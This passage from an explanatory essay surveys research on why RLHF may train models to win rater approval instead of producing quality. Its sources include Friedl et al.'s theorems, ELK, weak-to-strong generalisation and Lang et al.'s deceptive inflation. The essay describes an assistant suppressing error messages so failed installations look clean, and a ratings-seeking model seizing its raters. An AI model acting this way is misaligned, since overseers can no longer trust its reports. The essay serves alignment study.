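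The theorem also makes three large assumptions. The first is that the model and the world share the same variables, so every question refers to something the model represents. The second is that the model is optimal, which no trained network is. The third is that the model's answer affects nothing except its reward. This holds for a reward model, which scores finished outputs and can't change what the rater thought of them, but not for a policy that writes an argument for its answer, because the argument can change the evaluator's mind. The trained model's arguments changed evaluators' minds in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so the theorem leaves out one way that training can separate approval from quality.

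### What if the training labels contain no mistakes?

The second theorem is closer to the diamond vault example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method is *indifferent* between models that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator is perfect throughout training, both goals lead to the same answers. A model that always gives the evaluator's answer is therefore also optimal in training when judged by the truth, and an indifferent training method may produce it. When the evaluator starts to make mistakes, this model repeats them.

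The theorem is a special case of a result about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The earlier dataset of 1,000 agreeing cases corresponds to training in which the two goals match.

The paper calls a training method "indifferent" between two models if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If we grant that training may produce any model that does perfectly in training, then showing that the simulator does perfectly is enough to conclude that training may produce it. The proof shows this, but it doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. The theorem would still apply if 999 training runs in 1,000 produced an honest model and developers couldn't tell in advance which run would fail.

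The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour produces an honest model with certainty. But even when its feedback depends only on behaviour, ordinary training has an inductive bias, a tendency to produce some models rather than others that fit the data equally well. If that bias reliably favoured honest models, and developers had good reason to believe so, the training would not be indifferent between honest and dishonest models. When approval and quality agree in every training case, the outcome therefore depends on the learning method's inductive bias.

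### Is quality or approval simpler to learn?

Many learning methods favour simpler solutions, and developers can strengthen this tendency by penalising complexity. Christiano and colleagues first give a reason to expect this to favour an honest reporter over an evaluation simulator. The honest reporter needs to know only how each human concept appears in the predictor's computation, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world. If the reporter answers just one kind of question, such as where the diamond is, the honest version needs very few concepts, but the simulator still needs most of its model of people.

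In their counterexample, the simulator's complexity stays the same as the predictor grows, because it depends on how people think, while the honest reporter's translation can keep getting harder with no obvious limit. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, but if it represents the room as atoms or fields, the honest reporter needs a complicated rule to say which configurations are people. With a large enough predictor, the simulator becomes simpler than the honest reporter.

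An appendix illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts by imagining objects that move and collide. The honest reporter has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator has to contain only the rules people expect objects to follow. Its description grows more slowly, so it is shorter than the honest reporter's once the objects are large enough.

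If the simulator is trained together with a system that predicts the world, it may also get much of its model of people from that system, which has to predict what people will think and do. Christiano and colleagues consider such reuse almost inevitable, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because a simulator that models people on its own can still be simpler than the honest reporter.

Whether approval or quality is simpler to learn from preference data probably depends on the kind of mistake raters make. Approval is simpler in the case of the robot hand in front of the camera, because a model can detect whether the hand covers the object in a flat image without information about depth or contact. Confident tone is similar, since a model can detect it without checking facts.

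Popular misconceptions are different because they don't follow a general rule. Suppose raters recognise the right answer except on 50 unrelated topics, where most of them believe something false. A model that has already learned the facts can use them to predict quality, but it must also learn 50 exceptions to predict approval. A preference for simplicity would then favour quality, at least until the training data contained enough of those topics to make the exceptions worth learning. Simplicity gives less protection when the raters' mistakes are more regular.

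### Does the best predictor of ratings predict their errors?

In his *List of Lethalities*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters' errors are regular and can be described compactly, so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. A model that learns the ratings faithfully therefore learns "an unfaithful description of human preferences". He adds that a system that perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill the raters.

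The claim about prediction is hard to dispute where raters make learnable mistakes. Like Friedl and colleagues' first theorem, it rests on the fact that a predictor that leaves out the errors fits the ratings less well. The claim about catastrophe needs further premises. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a defender of Yudkowsky's argument, discusses several. As the defender notes, Yudkowsky's point is about what would happen if a system optimised hard for ratings. It leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system.

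The sceptic asks why a slightly wrong reward model should do more than slight harm. The defender agrees that small errors are tolerable if the reward model is approximately right everywhere, but sees danger in situations where ratings are far from what people want. A powerful system could create situations that its training never covered. The sceptic then suggests that a trillion examples of happy people could specify the concept of happiness in every respect that matters. The defender expects the model to learn the concept anyway, but not necessarily to pursue it. Pursuing ratings earned more reward wherever ratings and happiness diverged in training, and a trillion more labels from the same raters would not change that.

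A more promising objection is that a model may learn simple lessons, such as not hurting people, before it has learned in detail how raters work. These lessons may survive after it gets better at predicting the raters. The defender replies that a generally intelligent system would rely less on such habits and more on explicit planning towards a goal. The sceptic answers that GPT-4 seemed fairly general even though it may have been mostly a collection of overlapping heuristics.

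Neither participant has evidence that settles this, but Friedl and colleagues' theorem clarifies what the sceptic's argument requires. A habit that lowers reward in training can survive only in a model that falls short of the best possible reward. Every real model does, but whether the habit survives then depends on how far training goes.

The sceptic also expects developers to penalise the worst behaviour directly, for example by giving terrible ratings to a model that takes control of its raters in a simulation. According to the defender, a model that cared only about ratings might behave well in the simulation because the real raters are watching from outside, but still take control of the real raters if it could. Respect for people and a desire for high ratings would both lead to good behaviour in the simulation, so the test can't show which one the model has.

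The two participants agree that if raters knew everything, training would no longer push the model towards ratings. The defender adds that the data would then be consistent with the model wanting either happy people or ratings that indicate happy people, and that other factors, such as simplicity, would determine which. This is an informal version of Friedl and colleagues' second theorem.

A comment under the dialogue disputes that hard optimisation must end badly. It treats a rating as the sum of quality and an error:

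$$U = V + X$$

Here $U$ is the rating, $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The commenter, who reports having proved theorems about this with a colleague, argues that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and extreme quality is more common than extreme error, choosing the very highest-rated outputs still yields high quality. Another commenter objects to the independence assumption, and the objection seems right for systematic errors. Raters who trust a confident tone make their largest mistakes on confident wrong answers, so the error depends on the same features of the output as the rating does.

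### Can a student outdo its teacher?

Burns and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to test whether training on flawed labels reproduces the flaws, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises it. They took a weak model that had already learned a task and used its predictions as the only labels for training a much stronger model. The weak model stands in for the human rater, and the researchers know the right answers, so they can check whether the strong model does better than its teacher. They call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

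A model at the level of GPT-4, trained only on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the student could have scored 80% with correct labels, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap.

This is good evidence that a model need not learn its teacher's errors. A student that reproduced every label would have been no more accurate than the teacher. The usual explanation, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, is that a strong model already has good representations of the task from its earlier training, so the weak labels only need to draw out what it has learned. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. This should help when the student is right and the label is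 wrong, but it would strengthen any misconception the student shares with its teacher.

Theoretical work links the student's improvement to how much it *disagrees* with its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality, which it traces to Charikar and colleagues (2024):

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \leq \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

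The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is small when they differ for good reasons.

In the example of 1,000 comparisons with 100 fooled labels, the raters are the teacher, and their error is 10%. If a student matches every label on the agreeing cases but chooses the better answer in 60 of the 100 conflict cases, its misfit is 6% and its true error is 4%. If 20 of those 60 disagreements were instead mistakes on agreeing cases, its misfit would still be 6%, but its true error would be 8%, so $\epsilon$ would be four percentage points.

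Error-based shortcut detection would treat the student's disagreements as errors and undo its improvement.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists several explanations from earlier work for why a student may not copy its teacher's mistakes. Two of these are that training stops before the student has absorbed the mistakes, and that *regularisation* discourages the student from fitting every detail of the labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a 2024 theory in which the student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes.

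These explanations fit Friedl and colleagues' first theorem, which assumes that the model matches the evaluator as closely as its observations allow. A student improves on its teacher by not matching it that closely. The student may therefore copy more of the teacher's mistakes when developers train it for longer, or when those mistakes are easier to learn.

Human mistakes may well be easier for a language model to learn than a small model's mistakes. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text by people who trust confident speakers and repeat common misconceptions, but it is much less likely to have learned the quirks of a particular small network. The same concern applies to a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people. An experiment with a weak model as the teacher could therefore make the problem look easier than it is with human raters.

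*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) deals directly with systematic errors. It observes that earlier studies generally assume clean data for the new task, whereas real teachers and examples often have systematic biases. It proposes training the student on the weak labels as usual, then retraining it on the examples it is most confident about. This could help if the student is most confident where it has learned the intended feature. But a student that has learned to rely on a confident tone may be just as sure of its answers, and retraining would then reinforce the bias.

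*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic. Within its theoretical framework, brief training on biased labels does not give a *consistent* estimate, one that approaches the right answer as the data grows. Mixing the weak labels with the data used to train the original model does not generally solve this, because both sources are biased. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical. A student might still do much better than its teacher, but collecting more of the same labels would not remove the remaining bias.

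### From easy questions to hard ones

Weak-to-strong experiments use labels that are sometimes wrong, so they correspond to the theorem about learnable mistakes. The theorem about perfect labels corresponds to *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a model trains only on questions that people can judge correctly and then has to answer harder ones. Christiano and colleagues also first propose to train the reporter in the vault this way.

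Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training programs and gets every one right. The developers then use the model on programs with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect. A model that learned to recognise correct code and one that learned to predict the engineer's verdict would do equally well in training, but only the first would catch these failures. They include the generalisation of honest behaviour from easy tasks to hard ones in their list of subjects that need experiments.

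Difficult questions alone would not be enough for such an experiment. Suppose that developers test a model on 100 hard programs, and that the engineer would judge 80 of them correctly. A model that perfectly simulates the engineer's evaluations would score 80%. A model that tries to recognise correct code but lacks the ability to judge 20 of the programs correctly would also score 80%. Scores on hard questions, whether high or moderate, are therefore weak evidence for or against honesty.

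The developers can learn much more from which programs a model gets wrong. The simulator fails on exactly the 20 programs that fool the engineer. If the other model's failures were unrelated to the engineer's, only about four of its 20 would be among those programs. To make this comparison, the developers need the engineer's verdict on each program and a reference judgement, such as a full test suite, that finds the bugs the engineer missed.

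## Can quality be recovered if we know how raters err?

Developers who knew exactly how their raters err could correct the labels instead of replacing them. If an engineer approves a faulty program because he missed the bug, his approval is still evidence that he wants programs that work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no one can tell from behaviour alone which choices are mistakes. Developers would therefore need more than the ratings, the easiest source to use, to learn how raters err.

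They describe a person with two components. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and blunders. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every possible situation, a planner and a reward function fit the person when

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner would produce $\pi$ from that reward function. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is, which proves the theorem. So even if we knew everything a person would do, that knowledge alone could not rule out any account of what the person wants.

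Suppose that answer A is confident and contains a factual error, answer B is hesitant and correct, and a rater picks A 73% of the time. At least three explanations predict this equally well:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, worth one point | Mistakes the confident answer for the accurate one | 73% |
| A confident tone, worth one point | Recognises the tone correctly and makes no mistake | 73% |
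| Inaccuracy, worth one point | Mistakes the confident answer for the accurate one, and favours whatever seems to offer *less* of what he wants | 73% |

A developer who accepts the first explanation should train the model to be accurate, one who accepts the second should train it to sound confident, and one who accepts the third should train it to make errors.

An obvious test is to point out the error in A and see whether the rater switches to B. If he does, the second explanation must be revised to say that he wants confident answers until somebody points out an error, and corrected answers afterwards. The revised explanation again fits everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann's general method for making such revisions is to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. Watching people in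 more situations resolves some other ambiguities about their preferences, but not this one.

### Why simplicity does not help

The patched explanation looks contrived, and scientists routinely reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function would give the right one. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

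Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits reproduces the person's behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The contrived pairs add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. One adds the instruction "do this whatever the reward", and another adds "reward exactly this, then take the action with the highest reward". The proof assumes a programming language that can express these instructions briefly, and the result also holds if running time counts towards complexity.

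Reversing both the reward function and the planner, as in the third row of the table, also takes only a short instruction. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of someone's values from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is considerably *more* complex than the contrived ones. They argue, for example, that a full account would have to cover anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. It would have to specify the strength of the effect for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that the same person's view may change with how the question is asked. These arguments are plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't need them, because even if the sensible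 account were as simple as the contrived ones, its opposite would be about as simple too.

Yet people constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Their poker example shows how an assumption about beliefs can help identify a person's motive. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because few hands beat hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that he holds one of those few hands. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If we know that Alice expects to win, and assume that she acts sensibly on that expectation, we can infer that she wants the money.

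### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes assumptions of this kind about raters. It assumes that a rater sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and then compares outputs by their expected quality, with random variation that follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

Let $s$ be the full sequence of events and $G(s)$ its *return*, meaning its total value to the rater if he knew everything that had happened. He sees only $O(s)$, such as a log file, and assigns each possible sequence $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$. Standard RLHF takes no account of his beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good the events *look*, up to a constant:

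$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

Here $G$ corresponds to quality and $G_{\text{obs}}$ to approval. When $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than $G$, the difference is the rater's *overestimation error*. When it is lower, the difference is his *underestimation error*. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with the best possible policy:

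- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy increases the rater's overestimation error and looks better to him as a result of training.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy reduces his underestimation error but has a lower true return, because it sacrifices value to make a good impression.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever standard RLHF favours a policy that does not maximise the true return and does not favour the policy that does. The proof assumes that the events fully determine what the rater sees. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

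In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The assistant can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Failing this way carries an additional penalty, set here at 1 point.

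If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped (a total of 1) or failed and hid it (a total of −5). If he thinks the two are equally likely, he expects a total of −2. A visible failure has a total of −4, so the assistant looks better if it hides the failure.

The table shows the average values that Lang and colleagues' formulas give for two sets of conditions. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

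| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With an even chance of success, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors. RLHF instead selects a policy that suppresses them, because that policy looks worth 4.5 when it is really worth 3. This deceptive inflation disappears if the rater's suspicion rises above five-sixths.

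If the next installation has a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But the rater is now so suspicious that stopping looks very bad, and RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, with full logging. In this example of overjustification, the assistant loses 3.5 points of true value to show that it has hidden nothing.

Making raters more suspicious therefore doesn't solve the problem in general. When the chance of success is above zero but below one-third, stopping is the best policy, yet RLHF never selects it, however suspicious the raters are. An assistant that suppresses errors either visibly succeeds or produces the same log as one that stops, so it always looks better to raters.

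### When do known beliefs reveal quality?

Now suppose that the developer knows what the rater saw and how likely he thought each explanation was. Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much the rater's choices then reveal. Another return function $\tilde{G}$ predicts all the same choices if and only if

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

The constant $c$ doesn't affect which outcome is best, because it adds the same amount to every outcome. The important term, $G'$, must average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation he might make, and it must be a sum of rewards for individual states, such as "driver installed". If the only such $G'$ is zero everywhere, the feedback determines the true return function up to a constant. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, and more feedback of the same kind can't remove it.

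The CUDA example remains ambiguous even if the developer's account of the rater's beliefs is correct. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, his choices depend only on their average value. A return function that adds 100 points to success with errors suppressed and subtracts 100 from success with normal logging therefore predicts the same choices as the true one, but a policy trained on it would suppress errors.

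In their other main example, the developer can recover the true returns. An assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. With default logging, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. Every other sequence of events produces a unique log.

The developer can work out the value of the quiet installation in three steps:

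1. Compare a failed NumPy installation with Python present to one without it. Both failures are visible, so the difference in the rater's scores gives the value of installing Python.
2. Add this to the score of an empty log, which can only mean that the assistant did nothing. The sum is the value of installing Python and stopping.
3. Subtract this sum from the score of the ambiguous log, and divide by the rater's belief that NumPy was installed. The result is the additional value of installing NumPy.

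In the example, that value is 5 points. A trusting rater who thinks a quiet success is 90% likely scores the ambiguous log 4.5 points above the true value of stopping, while a sceptical rater who thinks it is 10% likely scores the log 0.5 points above. The developer divides each difference by the rater's probability and gets the same preference for both raters, since $4.5/0.9 = 0.5/0.1 = 5$.

The two examples differ in whether other feedback can separate the outcomes that share a log. In the NumPy example, the developer can work out the value of stopping after Python from unambiguous logs, which leaves one score to determine one unknown value. The two kinds of CUDA success appear only in the same log and always in the same proportions, so the developer has one score for two unknown values. Recovery would also fail in the NumPy example if the rater were certain that no message meant no installation,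 because the value of a quiet installation would then have no effect on his choices.

### How accurate must the belief model be?

Recovery also depends on getting the rater's beliefs right. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to a proportionately small error in the inferred returns. The size of that error depends on how informative the beliefs are, as the NumPy example shows. If the developer's estimate of the trusting rater's belief is off by up to five percentage points, the inferred value is between 4.7 and 5.3 instead of 5. The same error about the sceptical rater gives a value between 3.3 and 10.

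Lang and colleagues tested the correction on both installation tasks with a simulated rater. They trained one reward model in the standard way and another that accounted for the rater's beliefs. Across four settings, the corrected method found the best policy in three and the standard method in none. In the fourth, a CUDA setting with an even chance of success and 50% suspicion, the corrected method still learned to suppress errors because of the remaining ambiguity. The researchers attribute one of the three successes, also on the ambiguous CUDA task, to luck.

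Only the two NumPy settings therefore support the claim that correct beliefs reliably lead to the right policy. The experiment also gave the learning method the simulated rater's exact beliefs, so it provides no evidence that developers could discover a real person's beliefs. When ambiguity remains, the correction can produce a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does, and the paper includes a case where this happens for some of the return functions that fit the feedback.

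### Modelling raters who think in features

Real raters probably think about a few features, such as whether a program works and whether it is secure. They don't assign probabilities to complete sequences of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) rebuilds the theory around such features. This version also covers raters who see everything but lack the skill to judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof he can't follow.

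Each feature $\omega$ has a weight $R_\omega$, which measures how much the rater likes it. The true return of an output $\xi$ uses the features that the output really has, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$. The rater's score uses the features that he believes are present after making observation $o$, written $\epsilon_\omega(o)$:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

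The weights are the same in both formulas, so a mistaken rater wants the same things as an informed one but misjudges what is in front of him. Suppose that a working program is worth 10 points and a security vulnerability costs 8:

| Program | Rater notices a vulnerability | Rater's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no vulnerability | No | 10 | 10 |
| Works, obvious vulnerability | Yes | 2 | 2 |
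| Works, hidden vulnerability | No | 10 | 2 |

Standard training on these scores would teach a reward model that hidden vulnerabilities are harmless. A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can instead infer from the first two programs that he deducts 8 points for a vulnerability he notices, and deduct the same from the third program's score. If the rater never noticed any vulnerability, his scores would not show how much he minds them.

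Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no ambiguity remains in the returns it implies. This holds, in particular, if weighted sums of the beliefs a rater forms across all observations can reproduce every combination of features that can occur. The rater doesn't have to be right about every program, but each feature has to affect his beliefs about some programs, and not always in step with the others.

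Developers have no list of the features that a rater uses, so they can't write down his belief model exactly. Lang and Forré therefore give conditions under which a substitute works. A substitute *covers* the true belief model if, whatever the rater's weights are, some set of weights in the substitute reproduces both his feedback and the true returns. If the substitute is also complete, it lets the developer recover the same returns as the true model would.

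They prove that covering is equivalent to being able to write each of the rater's features as a weighted sum of the substitute's features, with the same weights for what is really there and for what the rater believes. Suppose the rater thinks only about "insecurity", while the substitute has separate features for memory errors and leaked passwords. The substitute works if insecurity is a fixed weighted sum of the two. If the rater minds leaked passwords only when a program is connected to the internet, the substitute also needs a feature for leaked passwords in a connected program.

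Adding features makes covering easier but completeness harder. At one extreme, a substitute could have a separate feature for every output and another for every observation. It would cover any rater, because it could reproduce any combination of returns and feedback. But we could then infer nothing about the returns from the feedback, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The substitute is useful only if it rules out some ways beliefs and reality might differ.

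Lang and Forré propose building the substitute by adapting foundation models, large models trained on broad data. They were encouraged by research on *sparse autoencoders*, which translate a language model's internal activations into features that people can interpret. Covering requires the same kind of linear translation. The substitute would have to represent both what an output is actually like and what a rater would believe about it. The second part resembles an evaluation simulator, except that developers would use its predictions to correct the ratings rather than train the policy to satisfy it.

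The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether a foundation model can cover a real person's beliefs. It presents the idea as a preliminary proposal, in the hope that it will lead to empirical work.

### Who checks the model of rater error?

This approach needs a correct model of rater error, and ratings can't confirm that a model is correct. For example, a score 4.5 points above the value of stopping fits equally well with either a rater who is 90% sure that NumPy was installed and values it at 5, or one who is 50% sure and values it at 9. One objection is therefore that developers would have to check the error model against reference judgements, which they lacked in the first place.

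This objection is only partly right, because the method requires two kinds of knowledge. One is what raters believe, which developers can learn by asking them. A rater who says "I think it installed NumPy" provides useful evidence of what he believes even if he is wrong, so he doesn't need to be an expert. He does need to have definite beliefs and report them accurately. Beliefs also differ from person to person, as Lang and colleagues note, so developers can't assume one rater's answers apply to everyone.

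The other is what the outputs are really like, and the objection is stronger here. In the installation examples, somebody can get the information the rater lacked by inspecting the computer. But if no available expert can follow a proof, there may be nobody who can tell whether it is correct, and knowing that the rater thinks it is doesn't settle the question.

Even then, a model of rater error might reduce the number of reference judgements that developers need. An expert who checks a program for vulnerabilities answers a narrower question than one who judges its overall quality, and developers can use the ordinary ratings to estimate how much a vulnerability should count. If raters make the same mistake in thousands of comparisons, a modest number of checks could reveal the pattern and allow developers to correct all of them. But this only works for mistakes that the error model includes.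 Training on the corrected ratings will still reward a policy for misleading raters in any other way, so developers would have to repeat the checks as the policy's outputs change.

Lang and colleagues concede that developers will know raters' beliefs only approximately at best. Their result about small errors partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't help a developer find out whether an error is small. They also suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones, or letting raters question the policy about what they couldn't see. In general, they advise caution about using RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. Covering is another way to address the problem, since developers don't have to identify the rater's exact features. But they would still need evidence that their substitute covers his beliefs.

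Armstrong and Mindermann would go further, because they argue that no observation can establish what counts as an error without a normative assumption. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will suffice. One such assumption is that an expert's untimed verdict is more reliable than a hurried rater's. This is uncontroversial when the rater overlooked a bug, since he would presumably have wanted to know about it. It is less obvious when raters prefer a warm answer to a slightly more precise one. They may be mistaking warmth for competence, or they may want warmth even at the expense of some precision. An expert can confirm which answer is more precise, but deciding whether the raters made a mistake still requires a normative assumption.

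## Which kinds of feedback separate approval from quality?

Training data favour quality over approval only where an output fools the ordinary rater but not the source of the label. The 50 expert-labelled conflict cases in the earlier set of 1,000 comparisons were hypothetical, but real labels of this kind can come from a test suite, a specialist with no deadline, a programmer who planted the bug, or a customer who has already bought the television.

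### Test suites and proof checkers

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with known correct ones, so the tidy layout and confident comments that may sway a reader don't affect the outcome. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used such tests to find programs that people misjudge. They sampled many solutions to hard competition problems from a version of GPT-4 until they had pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing program without running any code.

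The contractors' accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and with enough sampling the researchers could build sets of pairs on which people struggled. Whenever a contractor prefers the failing program, the pair is a conflict case that the test suite has already labelled correctly, so nobody has to know in advance what fools people. The researchers also gave the contractors comments from an AI critic, but these made no significant difference. Tests can therefore supply correct labels even where raters with AI help cannot.

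Test suites also give wrong results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, an older collection revised with new test cases. The revised tests reject wrong programs that the old ones accepted, and accept more of the correct ones.

Another program in McAleese and colleagues' paper shows how tests can miss a flaw. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "safedir". Its function checked whether the file's location began with that name, so it would also open files in a folder called "safedir2". The function would still pass a test suite that tried one file inside "safedir" and one in an unrelated folder.

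A proof checker verifies mathematics more completely than tests verify code. It confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules, so it catches any gap in the argument. However, it can't tell whether the formal statement expresses the theorem its author meant to prove.

Most tasks people give language models have neither tests nor formal proofs. Elasky and colleagues mention creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where training still relies on expert labels and ratings by other models.

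### Experts who judge what non-experts approved

*Sandwiching* is an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. The experts' verdicts on answers that the non-experts accepted are the labels that separate approval from quality.

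Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. The other used reading questions from QuALITY and gave participants only five minutes to consult a story of about 5,000 words. Each task had 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without. The researchers hired five people per task but excluded one from each group who scored well above the rest without help.

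| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with its best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The mistakes that remained are more useful for training than the average scores. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the four assisted people together reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but were right on only 81%. They reached the same confidence on 89 QuALITY questions and were right on 88%. In total, they felt sure of about 27 wrong answers, even though they were careful and free to question the model. Some had accepted plausible claims from the model that they couldn't check. An approval model would give those 27 answers high scores even though they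 are wrong according to the answer key.

More recent studies suggest that AI help works best when it points people to evidence they can check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed court cases in which the defendant had never responded. When checking a legal requirement took extensive searching through documents, an assistant that cited its sources cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

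Argument alone is a weaker guide to quality. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people were unsure of an answer, language models were as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for a truth. They were less persuasive arguing for a falsehood when the person was already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the initial answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is hard to help people judge an AI they know is usually right.

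Sandwiching needs experts who can do what the raters can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example of a task that may have no such experts: deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the question of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Breaking a research question into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but experts may still disagree about some parts.

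On other tasks, the necessary knowledge is spread across several people. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines a few ordinary labels with many *complementary* ones, which only rule an answer out. A heart specialist who can't name a patient's illness may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. If most raters had accepted heart disease as the diagnosis, her label would show that they had approved a wrong answer, though it wouldn't identify the right one.

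### Errors planted by someone who knows where they are

Developers can add mistakes to a model's output deliberately instead of searching for ones that raters miss. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Because the contractor already knows about the bug, the label can be right even when an equally skilled reviewer would miss it.

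A planted bug creates a conflict case only if raters prefer the worse program. If they see no difference between the original program and the altered one, approval predicts an even split and quality predicts that the original wins. Such a pair still favours quality, but less strongly than a conflict case does. To create a conflict, the contractor could put a serious bug into a program that raters prefer for its clarity and pair it with a plainer program that works.

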